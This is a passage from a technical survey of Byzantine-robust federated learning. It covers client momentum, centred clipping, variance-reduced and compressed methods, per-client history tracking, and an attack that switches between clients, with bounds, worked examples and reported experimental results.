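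However, a long average can point in an outdated direction, because its older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) split the error into drift and deviation. Drift is the distance between one honest client's momentum and the honest average, and deviation is the distance between that average and the current true gradient. Raising β reduces drift but increases deviation. A smaller learning rate weakens this trade-off because the model changes less while the clients are averaging, so the convergence proofs tie β to the learning rate.

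### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues paired client momentum with centred clipping, which shortens large differences from a reference vector v, normally the previous round's result. In each pass, the server updates v by

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

Here ‖mᵢ − v‖ is the distance between client i's vector and the reference, and the clipping radius τ is the maximum length of a difference after clipping. One client can therefore move the result by at most τ/n per pass, whatever it sends.

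For the earlier five gradients, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the honest differences add up to zero, the Byzantine difference shrinks from −101 to −0.5, and the result is 1.0 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. If the server starts from v = 0 instead, it shortens the honest vectors too, and one pass reaches only 0.3. A poor starting point therefore makes the result less accurate, although repeated passes reduce the error. Momentum also helps, because momenta change slowly and the previous result is usually a good place to start.

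After l passes, the theory bounds the expected squared distance from the honest average by

3 · (9.7δ)ˡ · (initial squared error) + 4000δρ²,

where ρ² again bounds the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. The first part shrinks only if 9.7δ is below 1, which is why the proof stops at about 10% Byzantine clients. At 5%, each pass roughly halves it. If the starting point is already within about ρ of the honest average, a single pass is enough. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum has to compare every pair.

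The radius τ is hard to choose. A large radius gives attackers more influence, while a small one shortens honest vectors as well as malicious ones. The value in the proof depends on the variance of the honest inputs, which isn't available to the server. The radius should also shrink as β rises, because the honest momenta move closer together.

### How fast training converges

With client momentum and any rule that meets their definition of robustness, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

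√( σ²(1/n + δ) / T ).

The expression omits constants and terms that vanish faster. A value near zero means that training has found a stationary point. Each part has its own meaning:

- **σ²** is the gradient noise, which larger batches reduce.
- **1/n** reflects the benefit of averaging over many clients, and without Byzantine clients it gives the best possible rate for ordinary stochastic gradient methods.
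- **δ** is the cost of not knowing which clients are honest, and adding clients doesn't reduce it.
- **T** appears under the square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

With 25 clients, none of them Byzantine, the sum in brackets is 0.04. If five of them are Byzantine, it is 0.24, so reaching the same bound takes six times as many rounds. Going from 25 clients to 1,000 while keeping 20% Byzantine lowers the sum only from 0.24 to 0.201.

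Unlike the earlier lower bound, this error goes to zero as T grows. This requires the learning rate and 1 − β to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and a higher δ requires a smaller learning rate and a β closer to 1. Many designers fix β at 0.9, which permanently leaves some noise in the momenta and adds a small error floor to the guarantee. Adding a correction for outdated gradients, known as momentum-based variance reduction, improves the dependence on T from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3).

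The proof also assumes that every honest client draws its data from the same source. This is more realistic for a data centre that distributes shuffled examples than for phones or hospitals.

### Tests of momentum with different rules

In the main experiment of Karimireddy and colleagues, 25 clients trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, with batches of 32 images. There were four attacks:

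- **Inner-product manipulation**, with 11 Byzantine clients.
- **The small shifts of Baruch and colleagues**, with five.
- **Bit-flipping**, with five clients that reversed the signs of their gradients.
- **Label-flipping**, with five clients that trained on false labels.

Momentum generally improved all five rules tested, especially against inner-product manipulation and the small shifts. Centred clipping did best in almost every case, and against those two attacks its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. These results are encouraging but fall outside the guarantee, because the Byzantine fractions were 20% and 44% and the proof covers only up to 10%. In a separate test without momentum, the accuracy of centred clipping hardly changed as τ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000.

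Around the same time, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested client momentum on a larger scale, with two attacks, six defences and 736 training configurations, each run five times. They studied the ratio of the gradients' variance to the size of their mean. Their version of momentum sums gradients without the factor 1 − β, which increases the variance but increases the mean faster as long as successive gradients point in similar directions, so the ratio falls. Where an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum always raised it, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%.

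A year later, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that momentum converges with six aggregation rules whenever fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. Their proof doesn't require the server to know the noise level. It bounds each rule's error by a constant λ, specific to that rule, times the largest distance between any two honest inputs. A smaller λ gives faster convergence.

Minimum-diameter averaging has the best λ. The server finds the n − b vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two of them, and averages those. With one Byzantine client among 100, the method's λ is about 99 times smaller than the geometric median's, partly because median-like rules pick a central point without averaging away the noise in the honest clients' vectors. But minimum-diameter averaging quickly becomes impractical because the server has to search through the possible groups of vectors. With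 25 clients, there are 53,130 groups if five clients are Byzantine and about 4.5 million if eleven are.

The experiments show no such gap between the rules. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran 7,560 training runs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, with β between 0 and 0.999. With five Byzantine clients and β = 0.99, the rules that their theory covers came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under all four attacks. Without momentum, the same rules did badly against some attacks, especially the small shifts. A rule that discards the longest vectors, and that doesn't meet their definition of robustness, failed on CIFAR-10 with or without momentum.

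They disagree with Karimireddy and colleagues about centred clipping. In their tests, β = 0.99 protected centred clipping against the small shifts but made it much worse against label-flipping, although it could do well at β = 0.9. This may be partly because τ has to be matched to β. A designer who adopts centred clipping should therefore test τ and β together, and against more than one attack.

### When clients' data differ

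Client momentum averages out gradient noise but not heterogeneity. If two hospitals have different kinds of patients, the hospitals' gradients differ in much the same way in every round, so averaging over rounds doesn't remove the difference, just as it doesn't remove an attacker's constant shift.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the honest clients' true gradients differ with standard deviation 0.5. Without momentum, the total spread is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. At β = 0.99 the noise almost disappears, but the spread is still about 0.505. A shift of 0.3, which stood out when all clients had the same kind of data, is well within the normal range here. Theorems for this setting therefore include an error floor of order κζ².

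Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, go further and argue that differing data makes client momenta drift apart, which can weaken or even break robust aggregation. In the algorithm above, this drift is limited. The expected gap between two clients' momenta is an average of their past gradient gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of those. But persistent differences between clients make up a growing share of the spread as the noise that masked them fades.

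Their alternative is to move the momentum to the server. Clients send ordinary gradients, and the server combines them with a robust rule into a vector ĝ. It then applies Nesterov's momentum, a variant that gives extra weight to the latest gradient:

1. z ← βz + ĝ
2. y ← βz + ĝ
3. w ← w − ηy

The clients store nothing between rounds, which helps devices that take part only occasionally, because a phone that joins once has no earlier gradients to average. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of tweets, the method converged faster and reached higher accuracy than the alternatives in most settings, both when clients had similar data and when their data differed.

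This method does not replace client momentum as a defence against time-coupled attacks. The server averages only after it can no longer match gradients to clients, so the lower bound of order δσ²/μ still applies. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the robust rule's expected output points broadly along the true gradient in every round, which is the property that inner-product manipulation destroys. Xie and colleagues proved that the median can lose this property near the end of training if honest clients have only a bare majority. Xu and colleagues accept that their method can be only as resilient as the rule it uses.

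### Bias in centred clipping

Persistent differences between clients also expose a weakness in centred clipping. In the example with τ = 0.5, the first pass gave 0.9, and further passes settle at 0.875 rather than returning to the honest average of 1.0. The Byzantine vector contributes a clipped difference of −0.5 in every pass, and the differences from the four honest vectors cancel it only when the result is 0.125 below the honest average.

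In statistics, the Huber estimator strikes this kind of balance by penalising small distances by their square and large ones in proportion to their size. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes centred clipping as approximating this estimator. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that centred clipping and the Huber estimator are equivalent for this purpose, and drew both favourable and unfavourable conclusions from the result.

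The good news is a much better guarantee. With the right τ, centred clipping tolerates any Byzantine fraction below one half, and its robustness coefficient is

κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

At δ = 0.1 this equals 1.0, between the proven bounds for the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. The right threshold τ depends on the honest clients' average and spread, which the server doesn't know. Wang and colleagues estimate both from medians. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a procedure that adjusts τ from pass to pass without knowing the honest spread.

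A bias remains even with the ideal τ. If all the Byzantine vectors lie far away in the same direction, and the server clips no honest ones, the squared bias equals δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest spread. That is 0.125 of the spread at δ = 0.1 and 0.33 at δ = 0.2. Momentum can't remove the part of the spread that comes from differing data, so an attacker can cause such a bias round after round, and it accumulates.

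Wang and colleagues propose ignoring any vector further away than τ. The −100 then has no influence, and the result on the five gradients is 1.0. This rule, based on the truncated-quadratic loss, did far better than the Huber estimator in their tests against large attacks. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, and distributed half the data by label so that the clients' data differed. All honest clients used momentum. Under bit-flipping, the Huber estimator reached 9.8% accuracy and the new rule reached 95.8%.

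The advantage is smaller in theory than in these figures. Both rules have the same proven κ. An attacker who places vectors exactly at distance τ also gets the same pull from both, since neither rule shortens or discards them. Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a worst-case error below δ/(1 − 2δ). The new rule therefore stops attackers from causing the error simply by sending enormous vectors, but a careful attacker can still cause it. A rule that discards distant vectors may also discard those of honest clients with unusual data.

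Bias can't fully explain the Huber estimator's failures either. On CIFAR-10, with 25 clients and a strong form of inner-product manipulation, its accuracy rose from 11% with two Byzantine clients to 42% with four, although the bias formula predicts more harm as δ grows. The attack vectors were about 35 times as long as the honest average with two Byzantine clients and about 16 times as long with four. A vector's length shouldn't matter once the server has clipped it and the passes have converged, so the estimate of τ or the limit of ten passes per round may have contributed.

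The ranking reversed under the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues. With seven of the 20 MNIST clients Byzantine and β = 0.99, the Huber estimator reached 94.3% and the truncated-quadratic rule 91.5%.

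## Reducing gradient noise further and compressing messages

With client momentum, averaging over more past gradients reduces noise but makes the average more outdated. Variance reduction eases this trade-off by having clients use earlier gradients to correct the latest one. The noise can then shrink towards zero while the message each client sends stays close to the current gradient.

### Why less noise leaves attackers less room

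The shift that an attacker can hide is proportional to the noise in the honest messages, so ten times less noise means a shift one-tenth the size. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, put this in numbers for the geometric median. They proved that its expected squared distance from the honest clients' average true gradient is at most

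((2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))² · (σ² + ζ²).

The first factor is 5.1 at δ = 0.1. Cutting σ² 100-fold with larger batches takes 100 times as many examples per round. Variance reduction is meant to achieve a similar cut with one or two small batches.

### A stored gradient for every example

In Byrd-SAGA, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, each client keeps the last gradient it computed for each of its examples. A round then has three steps:

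1. The client picks a random example and computes its gradient at the current model.
2. It subtracts the stored gradient for that example, adds the average of all its stored gradients, and sends the result.
3. It replaces the stored gradient with the new one.

The server takes the geometric median of the results. An oddly written digit gives an unusual gradient every time, so subtracting the old gradient removes most of what is unusual in the new one. The correction becomes more accurate as the model converges, because the stored gradients then come from models close to the current one.

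Wu and colleagues tested Byrd-SAGA with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients. On one dataset, the variance of the honest messages was around 0.1 with single-example gradients, 0.01 with batches of 50, and 0.001 with Byrd-SAGA. On another, batches of 50 were about as good as Byrd-SAGA. When a small neural network was trained on MNIST under an attack that made all the messages sum to zero, accuracy was 92.4% with Byrd-SAGA, 81.5% with batches of 50, and 26.2% with single examples. Batches of 50 did better than Byrd-SAGA under the other two attacks and with no attack, but needed far more computation per round.

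The main drawback is memory use. A client with 600 examples and a model of a million parameters has to store 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 gigabytes. The theory is also weak, since the permitted learning rate falls with the square of the number of examples per client. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, attribute this to robust rules being generally biased, when the usual proof for stored gradients needs the server's estimate to be right on average.

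### Occasional full gradients

Gorbunov and colleagues avoid both problems with Byz-VR-MARINA. The server keeps a gradient estimate ĝ and tosses a biased coin in each round:

- **With probability p**, every client sends its full gradient, computed on all its data.
- **Otherwise**, every client computes the gradient of one small batch at both the new model and the previous one, and sends the difference. The server adds ĝ to each difference.

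In both cases, a robust rule combines the results into the next ĝ. The noise in a difference depends on the size of the model's last step, so honest clients' messages become more similar as the steps get smaller.

The expected squared length of the gradient after T rounds is at most a term of order 1/T plus 24cδζ²/p. The proof doesn't assume a fixed limit on the gradient noise. If all clients have the same data, the error goes to zero. A logistic-regression test with four honest clients and one Byzantine client, each holding the whole dataset, agreed with the theory. The remaining error shrank by a roughly constant factor per round, which none of the competing methods achieved.

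Gorbunov and colleagues suggest setting p to at most the batch size divided by the number of examples. For a client with 600 examples and batches of 50, that means a full pass about once every 12 rounds. The client processes about 142 example gradients per round on average, instead of 50. All clients must make their full passes in the same round, so the others have to wait for the slowest. A small p makes full passes rarer but raises the guaranteed error floor, here by a factor of 12. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023) introduced a related method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, whose floor does not have this factor.

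### Correcting the momentum

Momentum-based variance reduction needs neither a table of gradients nor full passes. Write w′ for the previous model, and let g(w) and g(w′) be the gradients of the same random batch at the two models. The client sends

m ← g(w) + β(m − g(w′)).

This equals ordinary client momentum plus β(g(w) − g(w′)), which estimates how much the gradient has changed since the last round.

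Suppose a client has two examples, with gradients w − 1 and w − 3, so its true gradient is w − 2. The model starts at w = 10, the client's m equals the true gradient of 8, and β = 0.9.

1. The server moves the model to 6. The client draws the first example, whose gradient is 5 now and was 9 before. It sends 5 + 0.9 × (8 − 9) = 4.1.
2. The server moves the model to 4. The client draws the second example, whose gradient is 1 now and was 3 before. It sends 1 + 0.9 × (4.1 − 3) = 1.99.

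| Round | True gradient | Latest gradient | Ordinary momentum | Corrected momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.03 | 1.99 |

The correction works unusually well here because both examples' gradients change by the same amount when the model moves. In a neural network, the gradients change by different amounts, which adds some noise, though smaller steps add less.

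Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this update, combined with a robust rule, brings the average squared length of the gradient down to the order of

(σ√(cδ + 1/n) / T)^(2/3),

when all honest clients draw their data from the same source. To make the gradient ten times shorter, the bounds require 10,000 times as many rounds with ordinary client momentum, 1,000 times as many with the corrected version, and 100 times as many with Byz-VR-MARINA. The rounds don't cost the same, however. Corrected momentum takes two gradients per round instead of one, and Byz-VR-MARINA also takes the full passes.

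### Why compression brings the noise back

Clients with slow connections often compress their messages. In random sparsification, a client sends k randomly chosen coordinates out of d and multiplies them by d/k, so that the message equals the gradient on average. Suppose five honest clients all have the gradient (3, 1) and each sends one coordinate. Some send (6, 0) and the others send (0, 2), so the coordinate-wise median is one of these two vectors rather than (3, 1). Larger batches can't remove this noise. If clients send a tenth of the coordinates, its variance is nine times the squared length of the gradient.

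One fix is to compress differences, as Byz-VR-MARINA does. The compression error is proportional to the length of what the client compresses, and differences shrink as training converges. An earlier method, BROADCAST, combined compressed differences with stored gradients, but Gorbunov and colleagues point out that its proof allows almost no compression. Even on a fairly well-behaved problem, the proof requires the variance added by compression to stay below about a ten-millionth of the message's squared length.

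The other repair is error feedback, in which the client later sends what compression left out. In EF21, the client and the server keep identical copies of a vector h, which records what the client has sent. The client compresses the gap between its gradient and h and sends the result, which both sides add to h. Suppose the gradient stays at (3, 1), h starts at (0, 0), and the client sends only the largest coordinate of the gap. It first sends (3, 0), which leaves a gap of (0, 1), and then sends (0, 1), so h is exact after two rounds. Error feedback therefore works with top-k compression, a biased method that keeps only the k largest coordinates.

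Compression also lets the server reject any client that sends more than k coordinates, but this check doesn't stop a Byzantine client from sending false values in a message of the right size.

### Double momentum

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, combine error feedback with two layers of momentum. In their method, Byz-DM21, a client that has just computed a gradient g does the following:

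1. m ← βm + (1 − β)g
2. u ← βu + (1 − β)m
3. It compresses u − h and sends the result, c.
4. The client and the server both update h ← h + c.

The server applies a robust rule to all the clients' h vectors and takes a step. Byz-VR-DM21 replaces the first line with the corrected momentum from the previous example.

Li and colleagues show that the second average roughly halves the variance of the noise. At β = 0.9, the variance falls from 5.3% of σ² to 2.6%. But the average age of the gradients also doubles, from 9 rounds to 18, so the lower variance isn't an advantage in itself. A single average with β = 0.95 would do about the same. The argument for the second average is stronger when messages are compressed, because a term in the convergence bound that combines noise with compression error is proportional to (1 − β)⁴, rather than (1 − β)² as with one layer of momentum.

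Neither Byz-DM21 nor Byz-VR-DM21 needs full gradients, large batches or uncompressed rounds, all of which Byz-VR-MARINA requires in some form. Their guaranteed error floor is of order κζ², with no factor of 1/p. The one-layer version, Byz-EF21-SGDM, already had these properties. Byz-DM21 needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds to reach a gradient of length ε, and Byz-VR-DM21 needs on the order of ε⁻³. Li and colleagues say these rates improve with the number of clients when none are Byzantine, but their theorems don't show this, because the main noise term contains a factor of κ + 1, which doesn't vanish when κ = 0 or shrink as clients join.

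They tested the methods with 20 clients, eight of them Byzantine, on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Clients sent a tenth of the coordinates. The server first replaced each vector with the average of its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean of the results. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the worst of four attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, differing data | FEMNIST, similar data |
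|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 70.6% / 42.7% | 64.7% / 25.9% | 69.3% / 51.0% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 79.9% / 64.1% | 72.8% / 20.5% | 80.5% / 72.9% |
| Byz-DM21 | 80.9% / 63.9% | 72.3% / 56.3% | 82.4% / 78.0% |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 83.1% / 67.4% | 79.2% / 54.3% | 81.9% / 79.0% |

The second layer of momentum helped most on CIFAR-10 with differing data, where it raised the worst case by 36 points. With similar data on CIFAR-10, it barely changed the worst case and lowered the result under label-flipping by six points. Variance reduction raised the worst case by one to four points with similar data and lowered it by two with differing data.

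Several features of the tests make the newer methods, or all the methods, look better than they are. The figures are each method's highest accuracy at any point in 5,000 rounds, which may be well above its final accuracy. Byz-VR-MARINA used random sparsification while the other three used top-k, so its poor results may be partly due to the compressor. Byz-VR-DM21 also computed twice as many gradients per round as Byz-DM21. In a separate comparison of variance-reduced methods on logistic regression, no method was best against every attack.

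### When the variance has no limit

Most of these guarantees assume that σ² is finite. Under heavy-tailed noise, extreme gradients are common enough that the variance may be infinite. Language models and attention-based networks can produce such noise, according to *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2025). *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) adds that local steps and differences between clients' data cause it, and that wireless channels can corrupt messages with similar noise. A client with a fixed set of examples always has a finite gradient variance, but a few extreme examples can make that variance too large for the bounds to be useful.

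Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, weaken the usual assumption that the noise has finite variance. They assume only that the average of the noise's length raised to the power h is finite, for some h between 1 and 2, where h = 2 gives the usual assumption. At h = 1.5, averaging 100 independent gradients may reduce the typical noise by a factor of only about 4.6, compared with 10 at h = 2, so momentum alone gives less protection.

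Their algorithm adds two steps to client momentum:

- **Clipping.** Each client shortens any gradient longer than a threshold λ before adding it to its momentum.
- **Normalisation.** The server divides the robust rule's output by its length, so every step has length η and attackers can influence only its direction.

With high probability, the average length of the gradient is then at most of order

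((1/n + √δ)/T)^((h − 1)/(3h − 2)) + √δ · ζ,

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that δ stays clear of one half. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds at h = 2 and 32 times as many at h = 1.5. The guarantee applies to a single training run, whereas most of the earlier ones concern the average over many runs. This matters if an organisation can afford to train a large model only once.

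Tao and colleagues also analyse clipping the momentum instead of each gradient, and conclude that it converges equally fast. Their proof relies on a bound that implies the momentum's length shrinks towards zero as β approaches 1. The bound fails when the gradient is constant, because the momentum then settles at the gradient itself. The two versions performed similarly in most tests, but the theoretical case for clipping each gradient is stronger.

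In the tests, ten clients held very different data, and two of them were Byzantine. When the server used Krum after averaging nearest neighbours, gradient clipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by four to five points under each of five attacks. With a trimmed mean under sign-flipping, it raised accuracy from 17.6% to only 24.6%. The best thresholds lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and accuracy fell when λ was close to 0 or 1. To test heavier tails, the researchers made the clients' data differ more, so the results don't separate the effect of heavy tails from that of heterogeneity.

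### Costs, and the error that remains

The next table compares what each method requires of a client. Memory is the number of model-sized vectors the client stores, not counting the current model.

| Method | Memory | Gradients per round | Settings besides the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client momentum | 1 | One batch | β |
| Byrd-SAGA | One per example, plus their average | One example | None |
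| Byz-VR-MARINA | 1 | Two batches, or all data with probability p | p, batch size, compression |
| Corrected momentum | 2 | Two batches | β |
| Byz-DM21 | 3 | One batch | β, compression |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 4 | Two batches | β, compression |
| Clipping and normalisation | 1 | One batch | β, λ |

Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 also require the server to store h for every client, which is practical for ten hospitals but not for millions of phones that each take part once. A fixed p or β also has to balance noise against other errors, and the best value depends on quantities the server can't observe directly.

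As with client momentum, the error from differing data remains, since even full gradients differ from client to client. In the bounds that Wu and colleagues proved for the geometric median, the floor on the squared error in the parameters is proportional to 4(σ² + ζ²) for ordinary gradients and to 10ζ² for Byrd-SAGA. The second is smaller only if σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ², so the bounds don't justify Byrd-SAGA's extra memory when clients differ greatly.

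Experiments in which clients' data differ are also discouraging. On CIFAR-10, Byz-VR-DM21 lost 16 points under the worst attack when clients had similar data and 25 when their data differed. Xu and colleagues found that Byz-AdaVR-EF21, another method that combines variance reduction with error feedback, performed poorly in most settings with differing data.

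## Keeping a record of each client, and attackers who change identity

Client momentum and variance reduction use past gradients to make a client's next message less noisy. The server can also add up everything a client has sent and exclude the client if its total differs from the other clients' totals by more than chance would explain. The total of a small shift in the same direction every round grows in proportion to the number of rounds t, whereas the total of independent noise grows only in proportion to √t.

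### Totals that expose a constant shift

Suppose the model has one parameter. Each honest client sends the true gradient plus random noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 and never exceeds 1 in either direction. A Byzantine client sends gradients with the same kind of noise but adds 0.3 to each.

| Rounds | Typical total of an honest client's noise | Total of the hidden shift |
|---|---|---|
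| 100 | 5 | 30 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 750 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 3,000 |

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built an algorithm for convex losses, ByzantineSGD, on this difference. They assume that an honest gradient is never further than V from the true one. A round runs as follows:

1. Each client sends one gradient gᵢ, computed at the current model w.
2. The server adds gᵢ to the client's total Bᵢ. It also multiplies gᵢ by the model's displacement from its starting point w₁ (as an inner product) and adds the result to a second total, Aᵢ.
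3. The server picks a reference for each total. For Aᵢ it uses the median. For Bᵢ it uses any client's total that lies close to more than half of the others.
4. The server permanently removes any client whose Aᵢ or Bᵢ is too far from the reference, or whose latest gradient is wildly different from most others.
5. The server takes a step using the remaining clients' gradients.

The limit on Bᵢ is 4V√(T ln(16nT/p)), where p is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. It comes from a concentration inequality, which bounds the chance that random errors add up to a large total. With ten clients, 10,000 rounds, V = 1 and p = 1%, the limit is about 1,740. This is far above the typical honest total of 50 because the limit has to hold for every honest client in every round, whatever the distribution of the noise.

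The shift of 0.3 crosses this limit after about 5,800 rounds, but a shift of 0.17 never does. If training lasts a million rounds, the largest constant shift that avoids exclusion falls to about 0.019. An attacker can therefore avoid exclusion, but the longer the training run, the less harm it can do in each round.

The total Aᵢ catches an attacker who varies the direction of its pushes. A Byzantine client could push the model right whenever the model is to the right of its starting point, and left whenever it is to the left. These pushes cancel in Bᵢ but add up in Aᵢ, where they all have the same sign.

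Alistarh and colleagues proved that the final loss exceeds the minimum by the usual error of training with n honest clients, plus a term of order δDV/√T, where D limits how far the model may move from its starting point. This holds for any Byzantine fraction below one half. They also proved that no method can reduce the extra term by more than logarithmic factors.

### Extending the record to neural networks

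ByzantineSGD can fail on neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) found a simple attack that made ByzantineSGD exclude most of the honest clients, diverge or settle on a very poor model.

Their replacement, SafeguardSGD, keeps two totals of each client's gradients, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. Each total resets to zero when its window ends. The server permanently removes any client whose total exceeds the limit for either window, and each limit grows with the square root of the window's length. Because the model moves only a little within a window, the harm that Byzantine clients do depends mainly on the sum of their distortions, and the limits keep that sum about as small as accumulated noise.

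The two windows serve different parts of the proof. One part shows that the loss falls while the gradient is large. The other part shows that training escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, and this escape takes a different number of rounds. SafeguardSGD needs on the order of (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds to reach a gradient of length ε. Guaranteeing an approximate local minimum as well multiplies this bound by the number of parameters, which can be in the millions.

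The corresponding bound for client momentum contains δ + 1/n, where SafeguardSGD's contains δ² + 1/n. With five Byzantine clients out of 25, these sums are 0.24 and 0.08, which suggests that SafeguardSGD needs a third as many rounds. It needs fewer because it makes a stricter assumption about noise, a fixed limit V. Without such a limit, honest gradients could occasionally be enormous, and Byzantine clients could then forge enormous gradients too. However, V may be much larger than the standard deviation σ in the momentum bound, so SafeguardSGD could instead need more rounds.

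Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them Byzantine. Without an attack, accuracy was 91.7%. They compared it with the two medians, Krum, and Zeno, which scores gradients on a small set of examples. For each attack, the table gives the best result among these other methods, which sometimes came from Krum tested with only three attackers.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Best rival | Byzantine clients caught |
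|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts (0.3 standard deviations) | 91.8% | 33.4% | All |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 70.9% | All |
| False labels | 92.4% | 91.7% | None |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 79.3% | None |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 74.5% | None |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 33.4% | Between none and four |

The researchers designed the scaled attacks to defeat SafeguardSGD. At a scale of 0.6, the attackers stayed just inside the limits and lowered accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the same attack left accuracy eight points lower than the small shifts did. None of the rival methods used client momentum, so these results show that using history helps but don't compare different ways of using it.

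### How honest clients get excluded

Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that their results still hold, apart from logarithmic factors, if the noise has no fixed limit but large errors are as rare as on a bell curve. This weakens the objection by Karimireddy and colleagues that a fixed limit rules out even bell-curve noise, which has no maximum. Heavy-tailed noise remains a problem. The server must also set the limits without knowing the noise. In the experiments, the researchers set them by first running the task on an honest client, but a federated server may not have a client it can trust.

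Permanent exclusion is also risky, because a client with a temporary fault can never return and the model loses its data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer a variant that readmits every client at the end of each long window. It still performed well against the small shifts when it readmitted clients every six passes over the data. Karimireddy and colleagues reply that such resets are sensitive to the choice of window.

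The most serious difficulty for federated learning is that honest clients with unusual data look like attackers. Suppose a hospital's patients make its true gradient differ from the average by 0.3. After 10,000 rounds its total has moved by 3,000, the same as that of an attacker who shifts each gradient by 0.3, so the server excludes both at about the same time. To keep the hospital, the server would have to raise the limit in proportion to the number of rounds, t, and it would then never catch the attacker. The proofs for ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD avoid the problem by assuming that all honest clients draw their data from the same source.

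### If different clients attack in every round

A record of a client's past behaviour is useful only if it helps predict the client's present behaviour. That behaviour can change when a software update opens or closes a security hole, when hardware fails intermittently, or when an attacker stops before the server detects them. The set of Byzantine clients in a round can also change by chance as clients come and go, and *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) found that this alone can push their share of the round above the safe level.

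The earlier example with 1,000 clients shows why training cannot converge if a different group may attack every round. In that example, the server could use its records to detect the forged values of w − 7.07 only because the same 120 clients always sent them.

Now suppose the attacker takes over about 20 randomly chosen clients in each round. After 100 rounds, a typical client has sent w − 7.07 about twice, just as it would have if every client were honest. The records are statistically identical with and without an attack, so no algorithm can determine from them whether the best model is 0 or 0.14.

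Rules that treat each round separately, such as the median, require only a limit on the number of Byzantine clients per round, so they still work if different clients are Byzantine in each round. However, they remain vulnerable to small shifts.

### How three clients can defeat momentum

An attacker can defeat client momentum without changing identity every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) constructs an attack on three clients in which only one is Byzantine at any time. Each client is Byzantine for 1/(3(1 − β)) rounds in turn, or about 33 rounds at β = 0.99. The attacker aims to get a false vector v into every client's momentum.

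1. When a client's turn begins, the attacker adds a large vector to its gradient, about 49v in later cycles, which brings the false part of its momentum up to v at once.
2. For the rest of the turn, the attacker adds v to each gradient, which keeps the false part at v.
3. The attacker moves on to the next client. The previous one now follows the procedure honestly, but the false part of its momentum shrinks by only 1% per round. When its next turn comes, about 67 rounds later, the false part is still 0.51v.

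From the second cycle on, all three clients' momenta contain at least about half of v, even though two of the clients are currently honest. No aggregation rule can remove an error that every input shares, and the attacker can make v as large as they like.

Dorfman and colleagues ran this attack for 3,000 rounds on a simple problem with two parameters. At β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995, training stopped improving before it reached the best model, and the remaining error grew with v. The error did not grow with v when the same client attacked throughout. At β = 0.995 the attack needed only 45 switches, because a longer memory takes longer to clear. The high values of β that protect best against fixed attackers are therefore the easiest to exploit by switching.

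### Replacing a long memory with more work in one round

Dorfman and colleagues propose DynaBRO, which gathers extra gradients within a round instead of remembering earlier rounds. Its main steps are:

1. The server tosses a coin until it lands heads, and J is the number of tosses.
2. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current model.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to the clients' first gradients, to the averages of the first half of their gradients, and to the averages of all their gradients. Call the results r₁, r_half and r_all.
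4. The server takes a step using r₁ + 2ᴶ(r_all − r_half). If 2ᴶ is greater than T, it uses r₁ alone.

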